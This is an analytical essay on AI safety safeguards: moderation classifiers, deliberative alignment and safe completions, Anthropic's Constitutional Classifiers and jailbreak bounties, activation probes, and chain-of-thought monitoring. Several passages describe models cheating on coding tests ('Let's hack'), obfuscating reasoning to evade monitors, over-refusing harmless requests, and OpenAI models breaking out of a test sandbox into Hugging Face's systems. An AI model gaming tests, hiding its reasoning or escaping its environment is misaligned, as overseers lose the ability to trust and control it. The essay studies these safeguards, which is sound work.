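In the same announcement, OpenAI gives two reasons for keeping the older kind of classifier, one of which is accuracy. It found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and said that training one may be worth the effort for more complex risks. This is fairly credible, since a company launching a product has little to gain from saying that an older method sometimes beats it.

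The other reason is that reasoning takes time and computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers like those behind the Moderation endpoint to pick out relevant messages, and the Safety Reasoner reviews only those. The Gemini cascade is similar: a probe that needs little computing power handles most requests.

As an invented example, suppose a service gets a million messages a day, and checking one takes 1 unit of compute with the small classifier and 1,000 units with the reasoning model. Checking every message with the reasoning model would take a billion units. If the small classifier checks every message and passes 2% of them to the reasoning model, the total is 1 million + (20,000 × 1,000) = 21 million units, about a fiftieth as much.

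The disadvantage is that the reasoning model can't catch anything the small classifier fails to pass on. If the small classifier passes on 950 of 1,000 dangerous messages and the reasoning model recognises 90% of those, together they catch 855. Even a perfect reasoning model would catch only 950. OpenAI limits this problem by setting the small classifiers to flag messages generously and letting the Safety Reasoner clear the harmless ones. But it also has to keep retraining the small classifiers as people find new ways to ask for dangerous information. If the company put all its effort into the reasoning model, the small classifiers could become outdated and weaken the whole system without anyone noticing.

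Smaller models that work from a policy may eventually make the first stage unnecessary. Chakrabarti and colleagues built one, CoPE, with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which they estimate is about 1% of the size of the largest models. OpenAI had thanked one of the team, Dave Willner, in its 2023 announcement about GPT-4. They trained CoPE on the same texts paired with contradictory policies. A post that insults a group might break a strict policy on hate speech but be acceptable under one that bans only violent threats, so the model has to use the policy's wording to get both labels right and can't rely on what hate speech usually looks like.

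On Chakrabarti and colleagues' own hate speech test, CoPE had an F1 score of 0.91 and GPT-4o had 0.87. On their harassment test, CoPE scored 0.73 and GPT-4o only 0.30, because GPT-4o missed most of the cases. However, the team had written the policies for both tests and decided the correct labels. On Ethos, a hate speech test from outside the team, the two models tied at 0.84. The team tested only American English. They report that CoPE responds in under 200 milliseconds, but they argue that real-time filtering requires 100 or less. CoPE is a promising substitute for a small trained classifier, but these results don't yet show that a company could safely drop one.

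### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI's safety training changed in a similar way. Earlier methods trained a model on examples of good and bad answers, from which it had to infer the rules, as the 2022 classifier did. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the model the text of the rules.

Engineers first add the relevant safety rules to a request and have a model reason about them before it answers. They then remove the rules from the request and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In a second stage, another model with access to the rules grades the first model's answers, and training reinforces the better ones.

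OpenAI used this method for o1, its first series of reasoning models. In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared it with GPT-4o.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided harmful answers, standard requests | 99% | 100% |
| Avoided harmful answers, difficult requests | 71% | 92% |
| Answered harmless requests | 91% | 93% |
| Avoided harmful answers, requests with images | 99% | 96% |
| Answered harmless requests with images | 48% | 96% |

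The biggest gain was in requests with images, where GPT-4o had refused more than half of the harmless ones. However, o1 also gave slightly more harmful answers to requests with images. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment, because o1, unlike GPT-4o, could reason before answering.

OpenAI also used the old classifier to build another safety test for o1. It took a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and chose the 200 with the highest Moderation API scores in each category. The test would therefore miss any kind of harmful conversation that the classifier missed. OpenAI also used the Moderation API to filter o1's training data. Developers similarly used Perspective both to filter and to grade, but OpenAI's approach is less circular because a separate model graded o1's answers.

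Deliberative alignment still trained models to either answer or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show why that was a problem in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked o3, a later reasoning model, how to ignite a material used in fireworks from a distance. It gave a detailed answer with a list of components when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly. o3's response depended on what the user seemed to want, which a user can easily disguise.

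Safe-completion training instead scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. In an invented example, detailed instructions for a dangerous act might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details and suggests a licensed professional might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training pushes the model towards answers like this. The model still refuses if it can't help safely at all or if the user states a harmful purpose.

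Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of answers from the safe-completion model to be safe, against 87% from the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. An automatic grader rated the safe-completion model slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about crime, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor.

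They also compared GPT-5, which had the new training, with o3, which did not. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers about biology, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also a stronger model in other ways, so the controlled comparison, which found smaller safety gains, is better evidence for the method.

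Yuan and colleagues write that deciding whether to answer from the request alone was appropriate for early models such as GPT-4 in 2023, but wasted the abilities of newer ones. Arthur's FORTRAN example begins the same way, but OpenAI did not keep the old approach for long. It published safe completions only eight months after deliberative alignment. In February 2025, Anthropic had already reported a similar preference for answers that were both safe and more helpful, so OpenAI was perhaps six months behind. OpenAI's earlier work made the change easier, since Yuan and colleagues reused most of the training process for deliberative alignment and changed mainly the reward.

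OpenAI has continued to change the training. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Refusals still matter where the stakes are high, and OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably.

### What outside developers still use

OpenAI has changed less for outside developers. As of November 2026, the sample code in its moderation guide pairs GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, with the omni-moderation filter. The filter has the same 13 categories as in 2024. It is still free, and developers can't give it their own policy.

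OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) lists the filter's accuracy by category, on the same scale as the comparison with Perspective. Accuracy is 0.95 for sexual content but only 0.67 for instructions for self-harm. OpenAI ran these tests when it released the model in September 2024, and they do not cover newer data, so a developer reading the document in 2026 can't tell how accurate the filter is on what people write now.

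OpenAI has made the filter easier to use, though. Since 4 June 2026, according to *Inline Moderation Scores in the Responses API* (2026), developers have been able to get moderation scores in the same call that generates an answer, instead of having to send the text to the Moderation endpoint separately. In *New feature*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that this only returns a score and can't stop a harmful request from reaching the model. Developers who want to block such requests still have to check them first.

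Switching to gpt-oss-safeguard is much more work. A developer has to write a policy, test it, and run a large model on rented or purchased hardware. The models also handle only text, according to OpenAI's technical report, so a site that checks pictures would need to keep omni-moderation or find another image filter. At an invented price of $2 an hour, running a suitable machine all year would cost $17,520, while the endpoint is free. This expense gives a small forum a good reason to stay with the endpoint, whatever it has invested in the past.

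OpenAI has removed a little of this work. Its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, so developers of products for teenagers don't have to write their own from scratch. But outsiders in general find it hard to choose and connect tools. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report that developers who build on open models face many duplicate safety tools that often don't work together, and have trouble keeping them up to date as new risks appear.

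### The company and its customers

There is little sign of lock-in inside OpenAI. It had published a more flexible method by August 2023, and by October 2025 it described the Safety Reasoner as a core part of its safety stack. The two-year gap is noticeable, but much of it can be explained without lock-in, since GPT-4 was too expensive to run on everything and reasoning models appeared only in late 2024. OpenAI kept the small classifiers because they are cheap to run and sometimes more accurate.

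OpenAI's earlier investment is a reasonable ground for keeping its small classifiers, which are accurate because the company paid people to label tens of thousands of examples. OpenAI can check whether that accuracy has lasted by testing the classifiers against newer tools. Keeping a classifier that had started to perform worse than those tools would be a mistake.

Customers are more likely to be stuck, and some have made investments of their own. A developer who has spent months choosing a separate cut-off for each of 13 categories would have to start again if they switched to a tool that works differently. Staying doesn't fully protect that work either, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that cut-offs may then need adjusting. The endpoint is also free and takes a single call, which is enough to explain why a developer with no cut-offs to lose would choose it.

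It is also unclear whether most customers have a better option. For a harm outside the 13 categories, a tool that accepts a written policy is clearly better, and a developer who knows about the harm but relies on the endpoint alone leaves it uncovered. For ordinary hate speech or sexual content, such a tool could be only slightly better, or even worse. The comparisons in OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard name only other reasoning models, so customers can't tell from them how much accuracy they would gain by switching from the endpoint.

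Any loss of protection is also hard to estimate because few customers depend on the filter alone. Those who use it with OpenAI's models also have the models' safety training, and ElevenLabs, which generates speech, combines the filter with tools it built. The most exposed customers are probably small companies that use the filter to check what people post on their sites, since a model's safety training doesn't protect against posts written by people.

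These companies also depend on OpenAI to keep the service running. OpenAI could withdraw the endpoint, as Jigsaw is withdrawing Perspective, but it can't take back copies of gpt-oss-safeguard that people have already downloaded.

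## Anthropic's misuse classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic screens requests to its Claude models and the models' answers with trained filters called Constitutional Classifiers. It published the first version in February 2025 and a much cheaper one in January 2026. Since June 2026, it has depended on its classifiers to release models to the public that it would otherwise limit to a small group of approved users. Anthropic was not locked in to the first version, which it replaced within a year, but each stronger model it releases this way makes it harder for the company to do without classifiers.

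### From written rules to a trained classifier

A Constitutional Classifier starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about what the model may and may not help with. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, give an example about chemical weapons that permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic turns such rules into a classifier in four steps:

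1. A language model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse writes questions covering every category in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software translates and rephrases these examples, and rewrites some as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A model also invents new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones.
3. Engineers add harmless questions and answers from contractors, so that the classifier learns to leave ordinary conversations alone.
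4. They train a language model on the whole collection to tell harmful text from harmless text.

The 2025 system had one classifier for questions and another for answers. The answer classifier gave a new score after each token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the score passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. Sharma and colleagues found that it helped to train the classifier on its highest score so far instead of its latest one, because the system couldn't take back a decision to stop.

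OpenAI trained its 2022 filter on texts that people had labelled, but struggled to find enough harmful ones. Anthropic has a model write harmful texts, so the company can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating more examples. However, invented attacks may differ from real ones, so people still have to try to get past the resulting classifier.

### Three thousand hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by getting the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a subject. Universal jailbreaks are especially dangerous because an amateur building a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

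Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get a guarded prototype to answer ten questions it was meant to refuse. That figure is cautious, since the paper's best estimate from usage logs is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with one method, even at half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, the best attempt got six. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical in a product.

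Anthropic then trained an updated version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the share that ended in a refusal rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, so they are not direct evidence about this version.

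The classifiers did less well in a week-long public demonstration in February 2025. In about 3,700 hours of attempts, 339 people tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four people got through all eight questions in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had made the task easier than it would be for a real attacker by grading every answer automatically and leaving the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and retrain the classifiers if it found a weakness.

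### The replacement of January 2026

Further testing showed that attackers could sometimes disguise a question and its answer so that neither looked harmful on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system that Anthropic built in response. It works like this:

1. While Claude writes an answer, a linear probe reads the model's activations. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the running average of these scores passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second stage. About 5.5% of traffic goes there.
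2. In the second stage, a classifier that Anthropic trained from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judges the question and answer together.
3. The system combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

At the measured rates, about 55,000 of a million exchanges would go to the second stage and about 500 would end in a refusal. The second stage therefore clears 99% of what the probe flags. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner similarly clears harmless messages that small classifiers forward to it.

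Training the probe was difficult because each label describes a whole exchange. If a harmful answer and a harmless one began with the same innocent paragraph, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout it. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the points where the probe assigned the highest probability of harm, so that it could score the opening as harmless and still learn to recognise the harmful text that followed. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

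Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe and the second-stage classifier also make mistakes that are less alike than those of two ordinary classifiers, and together they caught more attacks than either did alone.

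Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by having people attack them. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
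| One classifier that judges both together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (final system) | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system adds about 1% to computation, assuming it guards Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same classifier would add a larger percentage for a smaller model. The estimate is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%.

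The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means the system records its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic describes the rate as 87% lower than the original system's, comparing it with the 0.38-point figure from 2025. The drop is only about a third when compared with the older design in the table. Both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

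Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,700 hours. They found one serious failure and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's failure rate, they would have found 3.7 serious failures on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of finding at most one at that rate would be about 12%, so the final system is probably more robust than the older design. The same calculation gives no real evidence that it is more robust than the two intermediate designs. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, after considerable effort and with automated tools. The best-supported improvement is that the final system uses much less compute.

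### Google DeepMind's probes

In the same month, Google DeepMind reported that it had put similar probes into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues, whose research informed those probes, worked on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from ordinary security work and even ordinary coding. Their probes read only the user's prompt, not the answer. When choosing thresholds, the researchers weighted false positives on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare.

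A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long ones. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much. A better probe design, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3%, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21% of those. Replacing a language-model classifier with this probe alone would save money but let more disguised attacks through, which is a sound reason to keep both.

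Anthropic had spent at least a year on its older classifiers, yet it published its probe system in the same month as Google DeepMind. OpenAI also uses classifiers that read activations. If the earlier investment had slowed Anthropic down, it would probably have fallen behind. The comparison is rough because Google had its own earlier safeguards, but it shows no sign of delay.

### Claude Fable 5 and the blocking of biology

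The classifiers became more important to Anthropic's business in 2026. In April, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organisations. In June, it released a successor to approved users as Claude Mythos 5 and to everybody else as Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards. If a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The same happens with suspected distillation, using a model's answers to train a competing one.

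Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It wrote in its launch announcement that it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-funded groups might want help with risky research and newer models were better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This ability is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

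Anthropic sent nearly all biology questions to Opus 4.8 because it didn't yet have a classifier that could separate dangerous biology from the rest precisely enough. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by "weeks or months", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

In a small informal test, seconds0 gave 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 blocked none of the 120. The 36% rate depends on the choice of subjects, and Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions in normal use.

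Anthropic decided that its narrow classifier no longer matched what the model could do, and replaced it with a cruder and stricter one. This is almost the opposite of what one would expect from lock-in. Biologists lost access to the stronger model because there was no precise tool.

Problems with the hacking classifier emerged within days. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that much weaker models, including the company's own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code. Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time,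 and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes the new limits as a response to the government's concerns.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Some of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak gives access only to harmless material. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier launch.

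### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard that worked in secret. Anthropic said in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that it would limit Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI in a narrow set of cases. Users would not be notified or switched to another model. The system would instead make Fable 5 less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt or adding steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that change a model's activations and so its behaviour.

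Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after a "massive negative reaction" (thezvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). It amended the system card to say that these safeguards no longer differed in nature from the others. Requests about a few kinds of AI development, such as designing specialised chips, now fall back to an Opus model with a notice.

Secrecy would have made mistakes harder to correct. Suppose an engineer asks a harmless question about training software and gets a poor answer. If she can see that the system switched models, she can report a false positive. Otherwise, she will probably assume that Fable 5 is bad at the task, and Anthropic won't hear about the error. A company that hides its safeguards therefore loses some of the evidence it needs to decide when to replace them.

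### Fewer false positives, from August to November

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and created new training data from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results or help a doctor with many clinical questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

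The retraining came about eight weeks after the launch, which fits the estimate of weeks or months. The 85% measures only how much less often the classifier intervened, so a classifier that flagged nothing would score 100%. Anthropic said it had checked that the new version would still generally flag harmful requests and risky research, but its announcement doesn't give the share of these that the new version misses, so outsiders can't tell whether protection became weaker.

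Herley argued that evidence can justify adding a security control but never removing one. Anthropic faces a different pressure from corporate security teams, because every false positive from a classifier annoys a customer who can complain, while a harmful request it misses usually produces no complaint. This encourages a company to fix an overly strict classifier quickly, but it could also lead the company to loosen one too far.

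Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology, but not hacking, among the subjects with the lowest false positive rates by September. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for hacking in the next version, Fable 5.1, because the model was more capable, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

Better rules can't remove every false positive because the same question can come from a vaccine researcher or from somebody planning an attack. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the germ it protects against. Anthropic has therefore begun to check who is asking as well as what they ask. When it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it kept its division between a guarded public model and a less restricted one. Organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for the less restricted model through two verification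 programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### New classifiers from an old recipe

Anthropic's speed is strong evidence against lock-in. It replaced its original pair of classifiers within a year, and retrained its hacking classifier in less than three weeks and its biology classifier in about two months. Its earlier work also made switching easier. Sharma and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that examples generated from a constitution could train other kinds of safeguard, including probes. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on about a quarter of the examples they had used for their classifiers.

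The basic method has hardly changed, though. Anthropic still writes rules, generates examples from them, and trains a classifier to block what the rules forbid. Cunningham and colleagues compared only versions of this method, so their results can't show whether a different approach would have worked better. They also trained their experimental probe on scores from an existing Constitutional Classifier, so it could have inherited that classifier's mistakes, just as models trained on Perspective's labels could inherit Perspective's. This risk seems smaller for the probe, because training with the original labels gave similar results and other language models graded the answers that attackers obtained.

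Anthropic has also put more resources into classifiers as it has come to rely on them. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Researchers at the US Department of Commerce have since tested those safeguards and judged them extremely strong. A different type of safeguard would need new tests, and after the events of June, Anthropic would probably want the government's agreement before making a major change. Both steps could delay a better method, even if nobody at Anthropic were attached to the old one.

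A greater danger may be that Anthropic has a financial reason to overrate its classifiers. If it decided they were too weak for its next model, it would have to withhold a valuable product from most of its customers. This pressure comes from future income rather than past spending, so a company with its first classifier would face it too. The same pressure gives Anthropic a motive to adopt more precise safeguards, which would let it sell more of what its models can do. Relying on classifiers for this reason is not lock-in, although it could lead to the same result if Anthropic misjudged how well they work.

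### Does a good safeguard lead to a worse failure?

Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are what "allows us to make it available to all users". Its scaling policy likewise permits the release of riskier models if safeguards reduce the danger enough. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that enabling releases in this way could make safety measures harmful.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. The argument about AI has four premises:

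- A safety failure will certainly happen.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
- Safety measures make AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
- People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong.

The premise about power partly fits Fable 5. Without classifiers, Anthropic would probably have limited a model this strong to approved users, as it did with Mythos Preview. But it would still have built the model, since Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards. The classifiers mainly increased the number of people who could use it, which makes harm more likely but not necessarily more severe. The income from those users may pay for stronger models later, and then the premise would fit better.

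A failure, which Cappelen and colleagues define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is much less certain. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, but an attacker who found one would still have to carry out the attack and avoid detection. Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days to help it spot attacks spread over many requests. Cappelen and colleagues call measures that limit the damage "mitigation" and count them as a challenge to the premise that more power means a worse result.

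Cappelen and colleagues argue that even if classifiers make disasters rarer, a longer wait for the next disaster gives AI more time to become powerful, so the disaster is worse when it comes. An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose that without classifiers a company would offer only a weak model, with a 20% chance each year of a disaster that does 10 units of harm. With classifiers, it offers a strong model, with a 1% chance each year of a disaster that does 100 units.

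| Expected harm | Weak model, no classifiers | Strong model with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| In one year | 2 | 1 |
| Over ten years, counting only the first disaster | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| Over ten years, counting every disaster | 20 | 10 |

The classifiers make things slightly worse only if one looks ten years ahead and counts only the first disaster. Ignoring later disasters would be reasonable if the first were so bad that nothing after it mattered, or if it made people stop using dangerous models. Otherwise, the later disasters count too, and the classifiers halve the expected harm.

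A company can also learn from smaller failures before a disaster happens. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access only to abilities weaker models also had, yet Anthropic responded by training a new classifier within weeks. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving fast enough, because near-perfect protection needs precise control and causing damage doesn't. They also point out that if a model is powerful enough, letting safeguards fall behind even briefly could be disastrous.

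The example assumes that the yearly risk from the strong model stays at 1%. If models became more capable while the classifiers stayed the same, and the risk averaged 2%, the expected harm from the first disaster over ten years would rise from 9.6 to about 18 units. If better classifiers cut the risk to 0.5%, the expected harm would fall to about 5 units, below the weak model's 8.9.

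## Monitoring what models write while they reason: OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's classifiers mainly guard against people who want to misuse a model. A company also needs protection against a model that does something nobody asked for, such as cheating on a task or leaving the system it is meant to work in. OpenAI's main tool for this has been chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated monitor reads the model's written reasoning. In July 2026, the monitors were not running on the tests where OpenAI most needed them, and in September the company reported that its newest model was harder to monitor. Earlier investment does not explain either problem, but a promise to protect this kind of monitoring whatever the trade-offs could create lock-in later.

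### Why the reasoning is readable

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass tokens up through a stack of layers that each do one step of computation. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it from the bottom of the stack. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any long enough chain of steps has to pass through the written text, which the model uses as working memory.

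Suppose a model has 60 layers and a problem takes 600 steps that must happen in order. The model can do at most 60 steps before it writes a token, so it needs at least ten passes and writes a token after each. In practice it would probably need many more passes, because a single token carries very little information.

This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, since a model could in principle give words private meanings. But models first learn from human writing, so they tend to use words much as people do. They also often write out their reasoning when they don't need to. A monitor can catch misbehaviour in that reasoning too, but less dependably, because nothing forces the model to write down what it is doing.

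Training also helps, because companies reward a reasoning model for its final result and mostly leave the reasoning ungraded. The model therefore has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025) that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, for cheating on coding tasks. An old monitor can therefore stay useful for a while after the models it monitors become more capable than it is, as long as those models keep reasoning in plain language.

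### What could end it

The position paper by Korbak and Balesni had about forty co-authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They called this kind of monitoring fragile and described several ways developers could lose it.

More training of the usual kind could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. If developers reward only results, nothing in the training keeps the reasoning legible, and the text could drift away from ordinary English. Developers might also grade the reasoning itself, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive. The model would then learn to write reasoning that scores well, which might no longer reflect how it reached its answer. Even grading only the answers can affect the reasoning, because the same parts of the model often produce both.

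The last threat is a new architecture that lets models reason at length in numbers without writing anything. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak called this probably the most worrying threat.

Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure how well they can monitor each model, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. They thought a developer might sometimes be right to give up some ability to monitor a model, for example if grading its reasoning made it much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor.

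They also declined to say whether companies should show users the reasoning. Users could report problems in it, but companies might then feel pressure to clean up embarrassing passages, which would make the text less informative. In 2024, OpenAI had already chosen to hide the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the position paper, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company did this mainly to protect the reasoning from such pressure. By his account, the wish to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring has influenced OpenAI's products from the start.

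### OpenAI measures its own tool

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarises a paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. They are of three kinds:

- The researchers change something in the model's task, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
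- They set a problem that has only a few valid solutions, and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- They pick something they can measure reliably, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and check whether the monitor predicts it.

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the model's reasoning did much better than one that saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Additional reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, made little difference to how easily models could be monitored, though OpenAI had data from only two large training runs. The results were much worse on one test of whether a monitor could spot reasoning about flattering the user.

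OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for a long time can be about as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. A company that chooses the smaller model uses more computing power and may give up a little capability. OpenAI calls this trade-off a "monitorability tax".

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a test of whether models can control what they write while reasoning. Researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters. The models' success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Larger models did somewhat better, but longer reasoning and more training made models worse. One small open model's score fell more than tenfold during training.

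OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that can't follow a simple instruction about its own reasoning probably can't disguise that reasoning. But the test is indirect, since following instructions differs from trying to mislead a monitor. OpenAI said it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low. It described the test as an early warning and promised to report the scores for future models.

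Both studies gave OpenAI good reason to invest in monitoring, but their results apply only to the models it tested. Six months after the second study, the company had a model with less encouraging results.

### Monitors that were not switched on

By March 2026, OpenAI had spent five months monitoring the coding agents its staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had checked tens of millions of trajectories, the records of what an agent did during a task. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them during OpenAI's deliberate tests, and none set off the most serious kind. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as some they had not reported. The monitor checked actions only after the agent had taken them.

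In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents*, a comment apparently from OpenAI staff adds that the company checks each trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models, which may detect things the newest one misses.

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment during hacking evaluations and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors ran on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The evaluations also lacked the safety classifiers and other controls that apply when customers use the models.

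Some of this was deliberate, because testers have to remove the safeguards that would make a model refuse if they want to find out how good it is at hacking. But a monitor that only watches doesn't prevent a model from showing what it can do, so the tests didn't require leaving it off.

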